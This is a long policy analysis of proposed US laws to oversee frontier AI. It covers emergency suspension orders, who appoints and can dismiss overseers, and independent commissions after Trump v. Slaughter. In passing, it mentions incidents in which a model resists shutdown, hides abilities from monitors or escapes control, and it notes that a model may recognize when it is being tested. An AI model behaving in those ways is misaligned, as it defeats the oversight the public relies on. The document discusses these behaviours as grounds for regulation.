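The Great American AI Act draft would give CAISI a firm legal basis and more money than its British counterpart has now. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the commerce secretary would appoint CAISI's director, as now. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. The draft therefore mainly addresses funding and leaves the overseer with little power over a model's release.

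The July FRONTIER Act has nearly the opposite balance. The secretary could stop a company from selling a model, using it internally or even continuing to develop it. But the bill hardly sets up the office that would do the daily work, as a critique on the forum LessWrong argues (*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*). The bill mentions only in a definition that the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary. Yet this official's many duties would include writing three sets of rules within 180 days, licensing auditors, keeping a register of developers and reviewing incident reports. Developers would have to report most incidents within 72 hours, whereas the June draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

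The bill does not say where the under secretary would find the staff for this, provides no money beyond the registration fees, and gives CAISI no role. Commerce could presumably lend CAISI's testers to the under secretary, but a future secretary could just as easily leave them idle in NIST.

Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to wait for approval, rather than wait to see whether the government objected. This would make the overseer's capacity even more important. Unless the law set a deadline, political officials could also favour one company by leaving a rival's application unanswered.

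The SAFE AI Act draft would rely most on the government's own expertise. Federal evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before release. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. That would be a lot of power for an office that had $10 million and no permanent director in November. The 18-month delay before most measures start would leave time to build up the office, but Hashim and colleagues consider that a very long wait at the present pace of progress. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency powers for a "serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's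 office.

The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower and would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down completely. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the Homeland Security secretary could order companies to use that ability. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. An incident would qualify if a model caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage through unintended behaviour, or if it resisted a shutdown, hid an ability from a monitoring system or escaped control. A company that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day.

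Under this bill, the secretary can act only after an incident, and incidents during structured tests do not count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might therefore not cover a repeat of OpenAI's July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. Yet Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that breach. Appealing an order would also be difficult, because the order stays in force while the company petitions the secretary, and the petition fails if the secretary does not answer within five days.

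Any of these bills that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Democrats behind FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE have all chosen Commerce, although a Democratic Congress has an obvious reason to hesitate before giving a Republican president's commerce secretary the power to stop a company's work. They may expect the president to veto a new agency, or they may think Commerce can start soonest.

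### One emergency order under the July FRONTIER Act

Suppose an auditor finds that a model already on sale can attack power grids without human help and that its safeguards no longer prevent this, and concludes that one attack could do more than a billion dollars of damage. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a foreseeable and material risk of that size is a catastrophic risk, and it is imminent if it is present or impending. The auditor has 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary.

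The secretary can start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary decision that the risk exists. Normally the developer would first get notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time for that, the secretary must explain why in writing. The secretary must also consult the under secretary but can ignore the advice.

The order takes effect on the day the developer receives it. It must identify the model, describe the danger and the restrictions, and state what would end them. The secretary can suspend the whole model or only its use by certain customers. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions and later models trained largely on the first one's outputs, so the developer can't avoid it by releasing a slightly different copy. Four congressional committees must receive the order within three days of the developer receiving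 it.

The developer has ten days to request an expedited hearing. If it requests one on day 4, the secretary must decide the case by day 34. The developer can see all the information behind the order, and the secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports it. This puts the developer in a much better position than Anthropic was in in June. But the department would still be judging its own decision, because the secretary can choose the hearing officer.

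If the secretary decides on day 34, the provisional order expires on day 41. No provisional order can last beyond day 45, and the secretary cannot issue another on essentially the same facts. To keep the model suspended, the secretary must issue a final order with a written finding. A final order issued on day 38 lasts 90 days, until day 128. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the latest facts. The secretary must publish each final order and explain any redactions.

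The developer can bring an ordinary court challenge only after the final order. If it sues on day 39, the federal district court in Washington must set a schedule by day 49. The court can suspend or cancel the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, and the loser can appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The order remains in force until a court intervenes. A violation can cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks the order faces up to ten years in prison. The developer can also ask the secretary at any stage to lift the order, and the secretary must answer within 14 days.

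Under this bill, a secretary could suspend a model for as long as Fable 5 was suspended, and lift the suspension before any court had reviewed the evidence. A developer could still challenge the law itself as unconstitutional. The improvements would be the written reasons, the hearing and the early notice to Congress. Forty-five days without ordinary judicial review seems long for a product that many businesses use every day. A judge could review a short emergency order within a week or two, in private if necessary, while access remained suspended.

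The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An export control letter issued for that reason would be unenforceable. But a secretary might give another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army, and argue that the procedure did not apply.

Anthropic's main defence in June was that other models could produce the same attack. That defence would not automatically succeed under the bill, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form, but not if it is available only from another general-purpose AI model. The secretary would still have to show a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A few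 minor software flaws would be unlikely to meet that test.

The bill does not protect the technical evidence well enough. The secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has published methods relevant to the finding, so a secretary who publishes no methods can suspend a model without an assessment. Congress could require an assessment for every final order and have the under secretary's advice sent to its committees in full. The under secretary would still have to be willing to contradict the person who made the appointment.

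## Requiring Senate confirmation for the person in charge

The Appointments Clause of the Constitution requires the Senate's consent for principal officers, but Congress can let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior officers" without it. Congress often requires consent for inferior officers too. So a legislator has to ask whether the head of an AI oversight office must face a Senate vote and, if not, whether a vote would still be a good idea.

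### How the Supreme Court tells the officers apart

The Court looks mainly at supervision to decide whether an officer is inferior. *Edmond v. United States* (1997) concerned judges whom the transportation secretary had appointed to a Coast Guard appeals court. The justices held that an officer is inferior if a Senate-confirmed official directs and supervises the officer's work at some level. The judges met this test because a senior military lawyer could remove them from the court without giving a reason, and a higher court could review their decisions.

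*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned patent judges in the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary appointed them, they could cancel a company's patent, and no Senate-confirmed official could overturn their rulings. The Court held, five to four, that the judges could not have that much final authority as inferior officers. They kept their jobs, but the Court let the head of the Patent Office, a Senate-confirmed officer, review their decisions.

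In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Court applied these tests to a panel of medical experts whose recommendations determine which preventive care insurers must cover. The panel's members were inferior officers because the health secretary could dismiss them at will and block a recommendation before it took effect.

### The under secretary in the FRONTIER Act

The July 2026 FRONTIER Act uses one line of its definitions to let the commerce secretary appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives gives the under secretary much more than clerical work. The officer would:

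- set minimum requirements for the safety plans that large developers must publish;
- license private auditors, and revoke a licence if, for example, an auditor loses its independence from the industry;
- order an extra assessment of one of the largest developers at any time;
- decide whether a developer has blacked out too much of a published assessment;
- receive incident reports, and summaries every three months of the risks from models that companies use internally;
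- raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine whom the law covers.

An under secretary who wanted to please the industry could exempt some developers by raising a threshold, but no under secretary could lower it, even after finding that smaller models had become dangerous. A licence is also valuable to an auditor because it gives immunity from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model the auditor assessed. The under secretary could not block a model, which is the secretary's decision, or sue for penalties, which is up to the federal and state attorneys general.

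The appointment is probably lawful. The secretary is a Senate-confirmed head of a department, and when a law does not mention dismissal, whoever appoints an inferior officer can normally dismiss them. Unlike the law in *Arthrex*, the bill does not bar a superior from reviewing the officer's decisions. An auditor who lost a licence might still sue, because the bill gives licensing to the under secretary and does not mention review by the secretary. Congress could remove most of that doubt by adding a sentence that lets the secretary reverse the under secretary's decisions.

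That sentence would make the officer even more dependent on the secretary. The Constitution allows an under secretary to serve without Senate confirmation only because a confirmed superior stays in control. If Congress wants an overseer who can make a final decision against the secretary's wishes, it has to require Senate confirmation.

The sponsors seem to have deliberately chosen to have the secretary appoint this official without Senate confirmation. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes the arrangement openly, and the June draft gave most of the same duties to CAISI's director, whom the secretary also appoints. The July bill changed the title to under secretary but kept the method of appointment, although the Senate confirms Commerce's other under secretaries.

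The best argument against requiring Senate confirmation is that it takes too long, but this is a weak reason to give it up permanently. The bill's main rules are due within 180 days, and the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, calculated that the Senate took an average of about 192 days to confirm President Biden's nominees. At that pace, the rules would be due before the person responsible for them had started work. Congress could solve this by letting the secretary name a temporary head for the first year.

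### The 2024 bill and later proposals

In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have put an under secretary in charge, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. The nominee would have needed experience and expertise in national security, but not in AI. The bill lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

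This under secretary could have taken up to 90 days to review a model and then prohibited its release, with an explanation to the developer. The developer could then have asked for another review or appealed to the commerce secretary, who would have had a further 90 days to decide. Because the secretary could have overturned the prohibition, the under secretary might well have counted as an inferior officer under *Arthrex*, in which case the Constitution would not have required the Senate vote that the sponsors did.

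Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the commerce secretary decides whether to block a model. The Senate confirms the secretary too, but for a job that also covers trade, weather forecasts and the census. It confirmed Howard Lutnick by 51 votes to 45 in February 2025, when hardly anyone expected him to control access to AI models.

Later proposals also rely mostly on the secretary. The House Science Committee's text (2026) would have the secretary act through an under secretary whose title is close to that of NIST's Senate-confirmed head. In September, Senate negotiators discussed letting the secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills of November and December, each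 of which includes a new Commerce regulator, but don't mention how the regulator's head would be appointed. If a law creates an officer but does not say who appoints them, the constitutional default is normally nomination by the president and a Senate vote.

### What confirmation adds

A nominee files a public financial disclosure and signs an ethics agreement, which lists the shares they will sell and the decisions they will stay out of. Many political appointees who don't need a Senate vote also have to disclose their finances, but senators can refuse to confirm a nominee until they are satisfied with the answers. They can ask at a public hearing whether the nominee would publish test results, or would tell the committee if the White House wanted a report delayed. Committees also commonly ask nominees to promise to testify when invited. Nobody can enforce that promise in court, but breaking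 it would be embarrassing and would give the committee a reason to issue a subpoena.

A hearing might have helped Collin Burns, the former Anthropic researcher who lost his job as CAISI's director after four days. Senators would have asked about his old employer before he started, and he could have publicly agreed to stay out of decisions about it. The White House might still have removed him, but it would have had more difficulty presenting a known conflict of interest as a surprise.

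Confirmation is also meant to give the public a known person to hold responsible, but it does so only if the law gives that person the decision. In August 2026, members of the U.S. Senate wrote to six officials without knowing which of them made the decisions, even though five had been confirmed.

### White House advisers and confirmed directors

A president can put an adviser in charge of AI policy without involving the Senate. David Sacks did the job as a special government employee, a temporary status limited to 130 days' work a year, and the White House gave him ethics waivers so that he could keep some technology investments. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that by July 2026 he had left but was still advising Trump. Such an adviser can speak for the president and get several departments to work together quickly. But presidents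 of both parties have argued that their close advisers do not have to testify to Congress.

The National Cyber Director also works in the White House, but Congress created the post in 2021 and required Senate confirmation for it. The present director, Sean Cairncross, previously ran a foreign aid agency and was chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee. Critics objected that he had little experience in cybersecurity, but the Senate confirmed him 59 to 35. Even with a confirmed director, the office asked OpenAI, without a clear legal basis, to limit the release of GPT-5.6, though senators did have an official they could call to explain the request.

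The director of national intelligence also needs Senate confirmation, and the law requires the director to have "extensive national security expertise". But a president can give a confirmed official major new duties that senators did not consider at the hearing, as Trump did when he put the current director, Jay Clayton, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force.

| Post | Who appoints | Legal power over a model's release | Who fills a vacancy |
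|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI director | Commerce secretary | None | Anyone the secretary chooses |
| Under Secretary for AI Security, July 2026 bill | Commerce secretary | Advises the secretary | Anyone the secretary chooses |
| Under Secretary for AI Safety, 2024 bill | President, with Senate consent | Could prohibit it, subject to appeal to the secretary | Acting official under the Vacancies Act |
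| National Cyber Director | President, with Senate consent | None | Acting official under the Vacancies Act |
| Director of national intelligence | President, with Senate consent | None | Principal deputy, or another acting official |
| White House AI adviser | President | None | Anyone the president chooses, or nobody |

### Dismissals and acting officials

Senate confirmation does not protect an officer from dismissal. In August 2025 Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of labor statistics, hours after her bureau published weak employment figures. The Senate had confirmed her 86 to 8 the year before. An AI overseer who reported that a favoured company's model was dangerous could lose the job just as quickly. Congress can try to restrict dismissal, but such restrictions raise constitutional questions.

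The Senate would have to approve a permanent successor, which should make a president hesitate to remove the person in charge. But the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 allows an acting official to do the work in the meantime. The acting official is usually the departed officer's first assistant, but the president can choose someone the Senate has confirmed for another post, or a senior employee who has worked at the agency for at least 90 of the previous 365 days. Bill Pulte, for example, became acting director of national intelligence after the Senate had confirmed him only to oversee mortgage finance.

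An acting official can normally serve for 210 days after the vacancy begins, and for as long as a nomination is pending. If the first nomination fails, another 210 days begin, and likewise if the second fails. A president could therefore rely on acting officials for 630 days plus the time that two nominations are pending. These limits do not apply to posts that need no confirmation, so the head of NIST could also serve as CAISI's acting director indefinitely.

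Congress could require a career deputy to take over if the post became vacant, but the law would have to state that nobody else could fill it. When the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau resigned in 2017, the bureau's own statute provided that the deputy would act as director. Trump appointed his budget director, Mick Mulvaney, instead. A federal judge refused to block the appointment, reasoning that the president could still use the Vacancies Act to fill the post.

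### Delay and easy approval

Confirmation has become much slower, averaging 192 days under Biden by the Partnership's count, compared with 69 days under Ronald Reagan. Anne Joseph O'Connell, a law professor, found in *Vacant Offices* (2009) that Senate-confirmed posts had no confirmed official 15% to 25% of the time from 1977 to 2005. The National Cyber Director's office had no confirmed director for about ten months in 2023 and more than six months in 2025, or over a quarter of the time between its first director's confirmation in June 2021 and August 2026.

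Senators sometimes delay a confirmation for reasons unrelated to the nominee. Trump nominated Sean Plankey to lead CISA in March 2025, and the Senate had not voted by the end of the year. Senator Ron Wyden was blocking the nomination until the agency released a report on the security of telephone networks. The hold left CISA without a confirmed director, but it gave Wyden a way to demand information that officials wanted to withhold. A senator could use the same method to obtain CAISI's unpublished assessments.

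The opposite problem is that a friendly majority may barely look at a nominee. In September 2025, Senate Republicans changed the rules to let the Senate confirm many lower-ranking nominees in one vote. They approved 48 people that month and 107 in a single vote in October. An under secretary of commerce could be confirmed this way. Each nominee still goes through a committee, but few senators can know much about each of 107 nominees when they vote.

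From January, Trump's nominees will face the new Democratic majority. If all 44 Republicans voted for a nominee, confirmation would still require six Democrats and the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Nominees should therefore face harder questions, but one whom both sides distrust may wait months while an acting official does the job.

### Appointees and career managers

In *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), the political scientist David Lewis examined whether political appointees manage federal programmes worse than career civil servants. He used the grades, from 0 to 100, that the White House budget office gave to 614 programmes under George W. Bush. Results counted for half of each grade, and purpose, planning and management made up the rest. Lewis compared programmes whose bureau chief was an appointee with those whose chief was a career manager, allowing for differences between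 the agencies and their work.

The programmes under appointees scored roughly five or six points lower than those under career managers. Appointees tended to have more education and more management experience outside government, but neither was associated with better grades. Career managers had usually worked in the bureau before and stayed longer, and both of these were associated with better grades. In *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (2012), Nick Gallo and Lewis extended the analysis to about 1,000 programmes and found that those run by people from the president's campaign or party did worse than those under other appointees or career managers.

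Presidents do not assign managers at random, so appointees may have had the more difficult or controversial programmes. The grades also came from the president's own budget office. Preventing a rare disaster is harder to grade than delivering a grant. It is still plausible that managers with more experience and longer service would do better at an office like CAISI, where a new head has to learn how to test models and deal with their developers.

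The studies are not an argument against Senate confirmation, because an under secretary chosen by the commerce secretary would probably also be a political appointee, with less scrutiny. A better lesson would be to pair a confirmed head, who answers for decisions in public, with a career deputy who runs the tests and stays when the head leaves.

### Extending the Senate's check to AI systems

The Senate votes only on top officials because it would have no time to consider everyone who works for them. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a commentary for LawAI, O'Keefe (2026) argues that AI undermines this arrangement. A president who wants something illegal done now depends on many soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. If a few AI systems did the work of a whole department and always obeyed, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of department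 head.

O'Keefe therefore wants Congress to prohibit certain kinds of AI in the most easily abused government work unless it has approved the particular system. Such work might include criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and military operations inside the country. One example is a system that combines data from many agencies, finds possible crimes and recommends whom to prosecute, which a government could use against its opponents. The president would submit a description of the system, its safeguards, its users and its test results. Congress would then negotiate changes and pass an ordinary law permitting the system. The ban would not cover testing, development or narrow systems that pose little threat to liberty.

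The exemption for testing reflects the difference between examining a model and using it. CAISI could test a new model without asking Congress, but the FBI would need permission before using it to choose suspects. The boundary is hard to draw, since an agency could call a long trial on real cases a test. O'Keefe accepts that the definition needs careful drafting. Limiting the length of trials and banning agencies from acting on the results would help.

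O'Keefe compares the procedure to confirmation, but passing a law is much harder. A nominee needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while a law must pass both chambers, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. In the new Senate, approving a Republican president's system could require 16 Democratic votes, whereas confirming a nominee could require only six. If Congress did nothing, the ban would remain, which protects liberty but could also keep a useful system out of government because of an unrelated quarrel.

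O'Keefe concedes that gridlock and Congress's lack of expertise are reasonable concerns, but replies that early Congresses decided details as small as soldiers' daily rations, that Congress still takes part in major defence purchases, and that it could create its own AI research office with staff for each party. Those precedents show that Congress can judge particular purchases, but not that it can keep pace with software that changes every few weeks. Although the proposal would let Congress approve routine changes in advance, a new underlying model might behave quite differently and would presumably need another vote.

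A hearing would also reveal less about a system than O'Keefe hopes. The commentary suggests that Congress could assess a system's "character" much as senators assess a nominee's. Senators can check a nominee's good behavior at a hearing against decades of conduct, but a new model has almost no record and may recognize that it is being tested. The idea is most convincing for the few systems that could decide whom the government watches, arrests or prosecutes, because a mistake there would do more harm than a delay of several months.

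## Creating an independent commission

Senate confirmation affects who takes office but not how long they stay. To make dismissal harder, Congress has often given sensitive work to independent commissions, beginning with the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. In June 2026 the Supreme Court removed most commissioners' strongest protection against dismissal, so an AI commission would have to rely on the remaining protections.

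### The parts of a commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, is a typical example. It has five seats, no more than three of which can be held by members of the same party. Commissioners need Senate confirmation and serve staggered seven-year terms. The law allowed the president to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

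A commission with several members prevents one person with poor judgment, or with hopes of a job at a developer, from deciding alone. Staggered terms keep a new president from replacing everyone at once. Party balance ensures that the commission includes someone from the opposition, who would notice if, as in Adam Conner's example, only one party's national committee got early access to a model. Members who can be removed only for cause can report an unwelcome test result without losing their jobs.

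Some commissions also have their own income, which makes it harder for politicians to underfund them. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, funds its own operations, whereas Congress sets the FTC's budget every year.

The president still has a good deal of influence because he or she chooses the chair from among the members. The chair usually runs the staff and sets the agenda, and could delay a test without a vote. A law could reduce the chair's power by letting any two members put a matter on the agenda.

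### How quickly a president can take over

The time between openings on a commission is the term length divided by the number of members. With five members on five-year terms, one seat opens each year, so a president can name a majority of three by the third year. With seven members on fourteen-year terms, as at the Federal Reserve, a seat opens every two years. A president then makes about two appointments in a four-year term and needs most of a second term to name a majority of four. The table's figures hold if terms are evenly spaced and nobody leaves early.

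| Design | A seat opens | Openings in four years | President's own choices become a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five members, five-year terms | Every year | 4 | In the third year |
| Five members, seven-year terms | About every 17 months | 2 or 3 | After roughly three to four years |
| Seven members, fourteen-year terms | Every two years | 2 | After six to eight years |

Control can pass to the president's party much sooner, so long terms protect individual members better than they protect a party's majority. Suppose a new president inherits a five-member commission with three members from the other party and two from their own. The majority changes as soon as one of the three leaves. If the five terms end in random order, one a year, the chance that this happens in the first year is 3/5. The chance that it first happens in the second year is 2/5 × 3/4, or 3/10, and the remaining 1/10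 falls in the third year. Even with seven members on fourteen-year terms and a four-to-three split, the chance that the first vacancy changes control is 4/7.

Early departures make the calculation even less reliable. In his first term Trump put four new governors on the Federal Reserve's board, twice the expected number, because some seats were already empty and some governors left early. When he returned in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. The Democratic chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as former chairs customarily do, which left two members from each party. In March, Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, leaving only Republicans.

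Dismissals can also stop a commission from working. When Trump removed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board was left one member short of the quorum it needed to decide cases, and it could not decide any for most of the year. PYMNTS reported that in 2026 he dismissed every member of the National Science Board, which oversees the government's main science funding agency, on a single day. By law, that board has 24 appointed members who serve staggered six-year terms, but the staggered terms did not prevent the dismissals.

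### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Constitution sets out how officers are appointed, but impeachment is the only way it describes to remove them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court decided that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, because the president has control over the people who carry out the laws.

The Court made an exception nine years later in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon after, and his executor sued for back pay. The justices unanimously upheld the restriction on dismissal, reasoning that the FTC used no executive power because it acted partly like a legislature and partly like a court. Congress then created many more agencies on the same pattern.

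In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court struck down similar protection for an agency with a single director but left the exception for commissions in place. Therefore, for the next six years, a commission was the obvious choice for a legislator who wanted to protect an agency's leaders.

On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that the restriction on dismissing FTC commissioners was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed to the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases against companies, and sue in federal court. He wrote that an agency carrying out a law against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it", so the president must be able to dismiss its leaders at will. The Court also overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

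The Court decided only the FTC's case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor predicted "chaos" as lower courts and agencies tried to work out how far the ruling reached.

But on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled for Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss. According to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, the Court ruled narrowly that Trump had not let Cook argue her case. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision more broadly, as upholding the governors' protection from dismissal because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which goes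 back to the First and Second Banks of the United States. An AI regulator has no comparable history, so if Congress copied the Federal Reserve's rules, it could not count on the Court to treat them the same way.

Trump had already tightened his control of independent agencies in another way. Executive Order 14215, of February 2025, told most of them to send their significant draft regulations to the White House budget office for review, as cabinet departments do. It also gave that office more say over their spending and made the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on them. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks. An AI commission would presumably have to submit its draft rules too. That review would not normally cover a finding about one model, so the commission could still tell a developer that its safeguards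 had failed without first asking the budget office.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the *Slaughter* ruling but doubted that Congress would have given commissions so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. He warned that a president could now combine the powers of several agencies against one company. An AI developer might survive a hostile safety review, but it would be much worse off if a competition inquiry and a securities investigation began in the same month.

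### What the ruling means for a new AI body

Whether Congress can protect an AI commission's members from dismissal now depends on what the members do. If they license developers, write binding safety standards, impose fines or block a model, they use executive power, and the president can almost certainly dismiss them at will. Longer terms or a better list of grounds for dismissal would not prevent this.

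The Court left more room for a body that only investigates and reports. It cited an earlier case that treated powers "of an investigative and informative nature" as possible aids to Congress. A commission that tested models with the developers' agreement and published the results might therefore keep for-cause protection. A commission that could compel access would be less likely to keep that protection, since it would be enforcing a law against private companies. CAISI's present work is close to voluntary testing, but no court has ruled on such a body, and the justices did not say exactly where executive power begins.

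They also left open whether Congress can protect judges on specialized courts such as the Tax Court from dismissal. Ordinary federal judges, who serve for life, are not affected. Congress could therefore have a protected body test models, let an official whom the president can dismiss propose blocking one, and require a judge to approve any block that lasts more than a few days. The president could still stop the official from acting on a bad result, but would find it harder to hide the result or to block a model without good evidence.

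A legislator who tries to protect the members of a more powerful commission from dismissal anyway should plan for losing in court. When the justices have found such a restriction unlawful, they have usually struck it down and left the rest of the agency intact. Congress would then have a powerful AI regulator under the president's direct control, which may be the opposite of what it wanted. Congress could write a fallback into the law, such as giving the courts the power to block models if the restriction is struck down.

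### ControlAI's bipartisan panel

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, proposed a commission in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, written when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. The plan would move the institute out of the Commerce Department and put several commissioners in charge. They would serve staggered terms, with roughly equal numbers from each party. Fees from the companies would fund the work.

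The commission would require separate licences to train a model with more than 10^25 operations (a tenth of California's threshold), to build a product on a licensed model, and to run a data centre that could perform more than 10^17 operations a second. A data centre running at that speed would take more than three years to reach the training threshold, so the plan would cover many sites that could not practically train a frontier model on their own. The commission would need a large staff to deal with them all.

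A separate board of experts would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. The plan does not explain what would happen if the commissioners disagreed with the board.

ControlAI modeled its commission on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose members have weaker protection against dismissal than it appears. As Gorsuch noted, the SEC's statute never expressly restricted the dismissal of commissioners, although presidents had acted as if it did. Licensing and ordering shutdowns are also clearly executive powers, so even an explicit restriction would probably fail after *Slaughter*.

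The fees could also give developers influence over the commission. ControlAI cites the Food and Drug Administration, which charges drug companies for reviews, but that agency renegotiates its fees and performance goals with the industry every five years. Because there are so few frontier developers, each might supply a large share of the commission's budget and would have a strong voice in such talks. Setting the fee formula by statute, with the same fee whatever the result of a review, would leave less to negotiate.

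ControlAI accepted that Congress might keep the institute in the Commerce Department or move it to the Energy Department or Homeland Security. But it advised against putting the institute in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, because legal rules on dealing with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies.

### Warner's AI Safety Board

Senate Democrats proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the Commerce Department. Their bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) defined a frontier model by how well it performed, or could perform, tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Mark Warner of Virginia, the vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, had introduced an earlier version in July. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), the board would have been based at NIST, but developers would have given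 their model weights to the NSA at least 21 days before release.

By September, Warner had changed his proposal to give the board itself access to models. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would have created an AI Safety Board to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. It would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, have safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

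On 29 September, the day technology executives met Trump at the White House, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure in which a single objection can stop a bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that he thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and was working on his own bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar.

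Warner's supporters doubted that companies would regulate themselves. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, asked whether firms heading for enormous stock market launches would put safety ahead of their share price. That is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't show that a board within Commerce should write them. The commerce secretary might still control the board's staff and budget. The public debate was mostly about the board's powers, but its size and who can appoint and dismiss its members would matter just as much.

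Cruz's idea of using judges fits the *Slaughter* ruling better than a protected board would, because a president cannot dismiss a federal judge over an unwelcome decision. Judges would need technical help and secure facilities. They can also only decide cases that someone brings to them, so they could check the overseer's orders but would not notice a danger that the overseer had ignored.

A compromise may be possible. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, supports compulsory testing before release, according to Roll Call. Even with their new majority, Democrats would need Hawley and three other Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. The bill would then need the president's signature.

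### Slowness, deadlock and access to secrets

Commissions are usually slower than a secretary such as Lutnick, who took only three days to act against Fable 5. Commission members have to read the evidence, meet and vote. A federal open-meetings law also limits private discussion among groups of members large enough to make a decision, though it has exceptions for classified information and trade secrets.

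But a commission can delegate urgent decisions. The SEC lets one commissioner act as a "duty officer" when there is no time to assemble the others, who then review the action. An AI commission could let its chair suspend a model for 72 hours and require a vote to extend the suspension. That would be fast enough for most emergencies, and the chair would soon have to persuade the other commissioners.

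Deadlock is a more serious problem, because a president can cause it deliberately. Suppose a commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to block a model. The four-vote requirement protects developers from a purely partisan decision. But if the president dismisses the two opposition members, the remaining three cannot block any model. If the law lets developers release a model once a review deadline has passed, the president has in effect ended the reviews without repealing the law. If developers must wait for approval instead, they cannot release new models, which gives them a strong reason to demand new members.

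A better rule would require different numbers of votes for different decisions. Two members could order a test or publish their findings, three could suspend a model briefly, and four could suspend it for longer. The commission would then remain a useful source of information even if its members could not agree on anything else.

The democratic objection to an independent commission is that voters cannot punish commissioners. Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that people know whom to blame when one president is responsible, and that agencies protected from the president do not escape politics because they tend to depend more on Congress. The ruling weakens this objection. The greater worry now is that a president can control commissioners while the public still thinks they are independent.

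An AI commission with cleared staff and secure rooms could also handle classified information, as members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already do. But intelligence agencies might share less with a body that includes the president's opponents. The executive branch also controls security clearances, so it could quietly keep a commissioner out of a review by denying or withdrawing a clearance. The law could require the commission to tell Congress whenever a member lost access to evidence.

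### Protections that survive dismissal at will

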